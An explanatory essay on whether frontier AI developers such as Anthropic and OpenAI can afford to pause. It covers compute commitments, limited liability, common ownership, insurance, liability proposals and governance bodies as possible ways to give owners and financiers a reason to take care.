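About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within 12 months, or $5.8 billion a month. Its revenue at the end of October was running at $81 billion a year, or about $6.8 billion a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If the company stopped everything for a month but still had to pay for compute, it would be $6.8 billion worse off, leaving aside wages and other costs. If it could stop paying for compute too, it would be about $0.9 billion worse off.

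Pausing only research would cost much less, because Anthropic could keep serving customers and, as long as they want more compute than it has, use some of the research chips for them. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion from customers with compute that cost $2.4 billion, or almost $7 for each dollar. Each added dollar of compute would earn less, because Anthropic would have to lower its prices to sell so much more capacity, but it needs to earn only $1 to cover the rent. A short research pause might even raise income. The cost would come later, if rivals released better models and customers left while the payments continued into the 2030s.

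A developer with spare chips can also rent them to another company. SpaceXAI, which trains its own models, already rents part of its data centres to Anthropic. Rental income makes a pause more affordable for the developer, but renting out the chips may not make the pause safer for anyone else, because the most likely customer is a rival. If every developer paused research at once, many of the chips might go unrented.

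Anthropic can afford a long pause. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale brings the total to about $250 billion. That would cover three and a half years of compute payments at the coming year's rate. Payments will rise as suppliers deliver more, and at the $103 billion a year that Tom's Hardware estimates for the five largest deals, the money would last about 29 months, not counting wages. The company has already delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If Anthropic will not slow down by itself, as thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the registration statement, lack of money isn't the reason. The commentary also concludes that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build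 better AI.

Its profits are small compared with these sums. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $567 million in the third, when revenue was $17 billion. The loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

OpenAI has published much less. A source quoted in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* said its revenue had reached $50 billion a year by October 2026, with $70 billion projected by the end of the year. Axios had put the figure near $70 billion in September, so neither number is reliable. OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to use more than $17 billion of cash in 2026, but that forecast is now old.

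Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that its compute commitments came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. Over five years that averages $120 billion a year, 2.4 times the October revenue figure. The $103 billion estimate for Anthropic is 1.3 times its revenue. OpenAI therefore probably depends more than Anthropic on its next round of investors, which gives them more power to slow it down or speed it up. Its compute payments did not prevent it from stopping training several times in 2026, though the longest stops lasted only weeks.

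### When owners cannot lose enough

Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in 1976 why owners who have borrowed money may prefer a bad gamble. Suppose a company owes 100. A safe project will leave it with 110, of which the owners keep 10. A gamble will leave it with 180 or nothing, with equal odds. The gamble is worth 90 on average, but the owners keep an average of 40 because the lenders bear most of the loss. Economists call this risk-shifting.

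Lenders can anticipate this, so they charge more interest or forbid certain projects. People who might die in an AI catastrophe have no contract with the developer, so they can do neither. Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in 1986 and showed that someone who can't pay for all the harm he might cause will take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity.

In the invented project, scaling up without a test is worth −20. Suppose that the owners can lose no more than 100 of the possible 1,000, on top of the money they spend on the project. For them it is worth

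0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 100 − 100 = 70

so they go ahead. The other 90 in expected losses falls on people outside the company.

The owners would still gain from testing the pilot first if the test never failed a safe system. The project would be worth 85 to them with the test and 70 without it, a gain of 15 from a test that is worth 87 to everyone together. If the test fails a fifth of safe systems, the project is worth about 65 to the owners, so they do better by not testing. Limited liability therefore makes them reject a useful test because it sometimes fails safe systems.

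The problem becomes smaller as a developer grows richer. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion after their first day of trading, and an accident costing $100 billion would hurt its owners badly. The founders, who own about 10 percent, have more reason to fear it than a fund with a thousand other investments. But most of a developer's market value comes from expected future profits, and an accident could destroy that value before any victim collected it. Even $1.3 trillion is only about 0.04 percent of the $3.4 quadrillion value of all American lives.

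Market prices can't be expected to reflect the risk of human extinction either. thezvi observes that Anthropic's shares would perform the same as its bonds if its AI killed everyone. A lender worried about bankruptcy will charge more interest, but no interest rate can compensate anyone for extinction.

### Owners with a stake in every developer

An investor who owns shares in several rival companies may not want them to compete. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft all have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured.

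In the hypothetical race to deploy an AGI, the prize is 200, the cost is 50 and there is a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that hits both developers. Suppose the catastrophe can cost each developer's owner at most 100. For an owner of only the leader, deploying first is worth an expected prize of 120, minus an expected loss of 40 and the cost of 50, which leaves 30. An owner of both developers would lose on both, so the value is 120 − 80 − 50 = −10, and this owner would prefer that neither deployed. In Gan's model of three developers, where competition for the prize causes much of the haste, owners who did not care which company won would have little reason to compete.

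José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) found that common ownership raised American air fares by 3 to 7 percent, which suggests that airlines compete less when they share owners. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airlines in 2022 and found no such effect. Raising a price is far easier than abandoning a race, so if economists can't agree whether common owners reduce competition over air fares, there is little reason to rely on common owners to stop a training run.

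A universal owner, such as a large pension fund, holds a small share of almost the whole economy, so it has reason to oppose a project that enriches one company by damaging the rest. Consider a project that costs $100 billion, would be worth $130 billion if it succeeded, and has a 4 percent chance of destroying itself and causing $1,000 billion of outside damage. Its expected value is $24.8 billion to its developer and −$15.2 billion to society. A fund that owned 1 percent of everything would expect to gain $248 million from the developer and lose $400 million from the damage. But the fund loses money only when the damage reduces the profits of companies it owns, and deaths affect its returns only in that way. If less than 62 percent of the damage fell on those companies, the fund would expect a net gain and have a financial reason to support the project.

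Some evidence suggests that universal owners act on this reasoning. A 2021 study by Azar and colleagues found that companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street held larger stakes later emitted less carbon. This is a correlation, and the fund managers may have chosen to press companies that were ready to change. In the same year, the small fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with about 0.02 percent of the shares, because the three large managers voted with it.

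According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's main business partners hold non-voting shares, and Amazon has neither a board seat nor the right to send an observer. Shareholders who want Anthropic to be more cautious or to move faster therefore have little power over it.

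Suppliers do have one strong form of control, which is refusing to provide compute. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, Anthropic reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs. Their reasons were commercial, and Anthropic turned to other suppliers at a higher price.

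### Attaching safety to the money

An investor could make a tranche of funding depend on a safety test. Companies already issue sustainability-linked bonds, which pay lenders more interest if the company misses an environmental target. The Italian energy company Enel missed its 2023 emissions target and paid an extra quarter of a percentage point of interest on several of its bonds. The clause worked as written, but the penalty was small. A quarter point on $100 billion of AI debt would be $250 million a year, roughly what Anthropic earns in a day. Withholding a whole tranche would put more pressure on a developer, provided that it needed the money and couldn't get it from someone less demanding. Anthropic has $250 billion, so this wouldn't put much pressure on it for now.

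The condition could go into the compute contracts instead. A supplier might agree to suspend the developer's payments for as long as an outside evaluator confirmed that the developer had stopped work for safety reasons. If there were a 10 percent chance each year of a three-month stop, the clause would cost the supplier an average of 2.5 percent of the yearly rent, or $1.75 billion on a rent of $70 billion. The supplier would charge somewhat more than that, because all its customers might stop at the same time, but this is one of the cheaper ways to keep the option to pause. No contract terms published so far include such a clause.

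Insurance premiums could make AI developers pay for risk before an accident happens. Shavell found that compulsory insurance restores the incentive to take care if insurers can observe how careful a company is, but may weaken it if they can't. American nuclear operators share a pool of about $16 billion, to which each must contribute after a serious accident at any operator's plant. This gives them a reason to watch one another, and since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident they have run a joint institute that inspects every plant. Insurers use its ratings to set premiums. Frontier developers could copy this arrangement, though inspectors know much less about what makes an AI system safe than about what makes a reactor safe.

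Insurance cover is usually far too small for the worst case. Japan made nuclear operators liable without limit but required only ¥120 billion of cover for each plant. The 2011 Fukushima accident cost more than ¥20 trillion, and the government kept the operator solvent with public money. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk. The next month, it reported that several large insurers wanted permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

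Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that if no company can pay for a catastrophe, courts could award higher damages for the smaller accidents that reveal the danger. Suppose that each catastrophe costing 1,000 is preceded on average by 20 minor accidents of the same kind. Adding 50 to the damages for each minor accident would make a developer expect to pay the full cost, in amounts it can afford. The July attack on Hugging Face is the sort of case he had in mind. However, the ratio of minor accidents to catastrophes is unknown, so a court would have to rely on the same widely varying expert judgments as everyone else. A developer would also gain by hiding minor accidents unless the law punished hiding them more heavily.

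A reserved budget protects safety work if a developer later changes its mind. American nuclear operators must pay into trust funds for dismantling their reactors, and can't spend the money on anything else. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute for alignment had no such protection. A developer could put money or prepaid compute under an outside trustee before a training run. This would be easy to enforce, though it can only guarantee that the budget is spent on safety research. The trustee would also need technical staff to tell that research from capability research.

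Governance rights are the most direct instrument, but their record is mixed. OpenAI's non-profit board used its formal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Almost all the employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board could not stop the staff and Microsoft from taking the company's value elsewhere.

Anthropic's trust has so far avoided such a test. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they are better placed than any investor to choose a costly delay. But thezvi points out that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and doubts that it works as an AI safety body. The trust was already in place in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. In its amended registration statement, Anthropic disclosed that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically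 faster progress caused by AI, which will require further safeguards. The directors who decide on those safeguards will have a legal duty to balance shareholders' money against everyone else's interests, and the company has $70 billion of compute bills due within the year.
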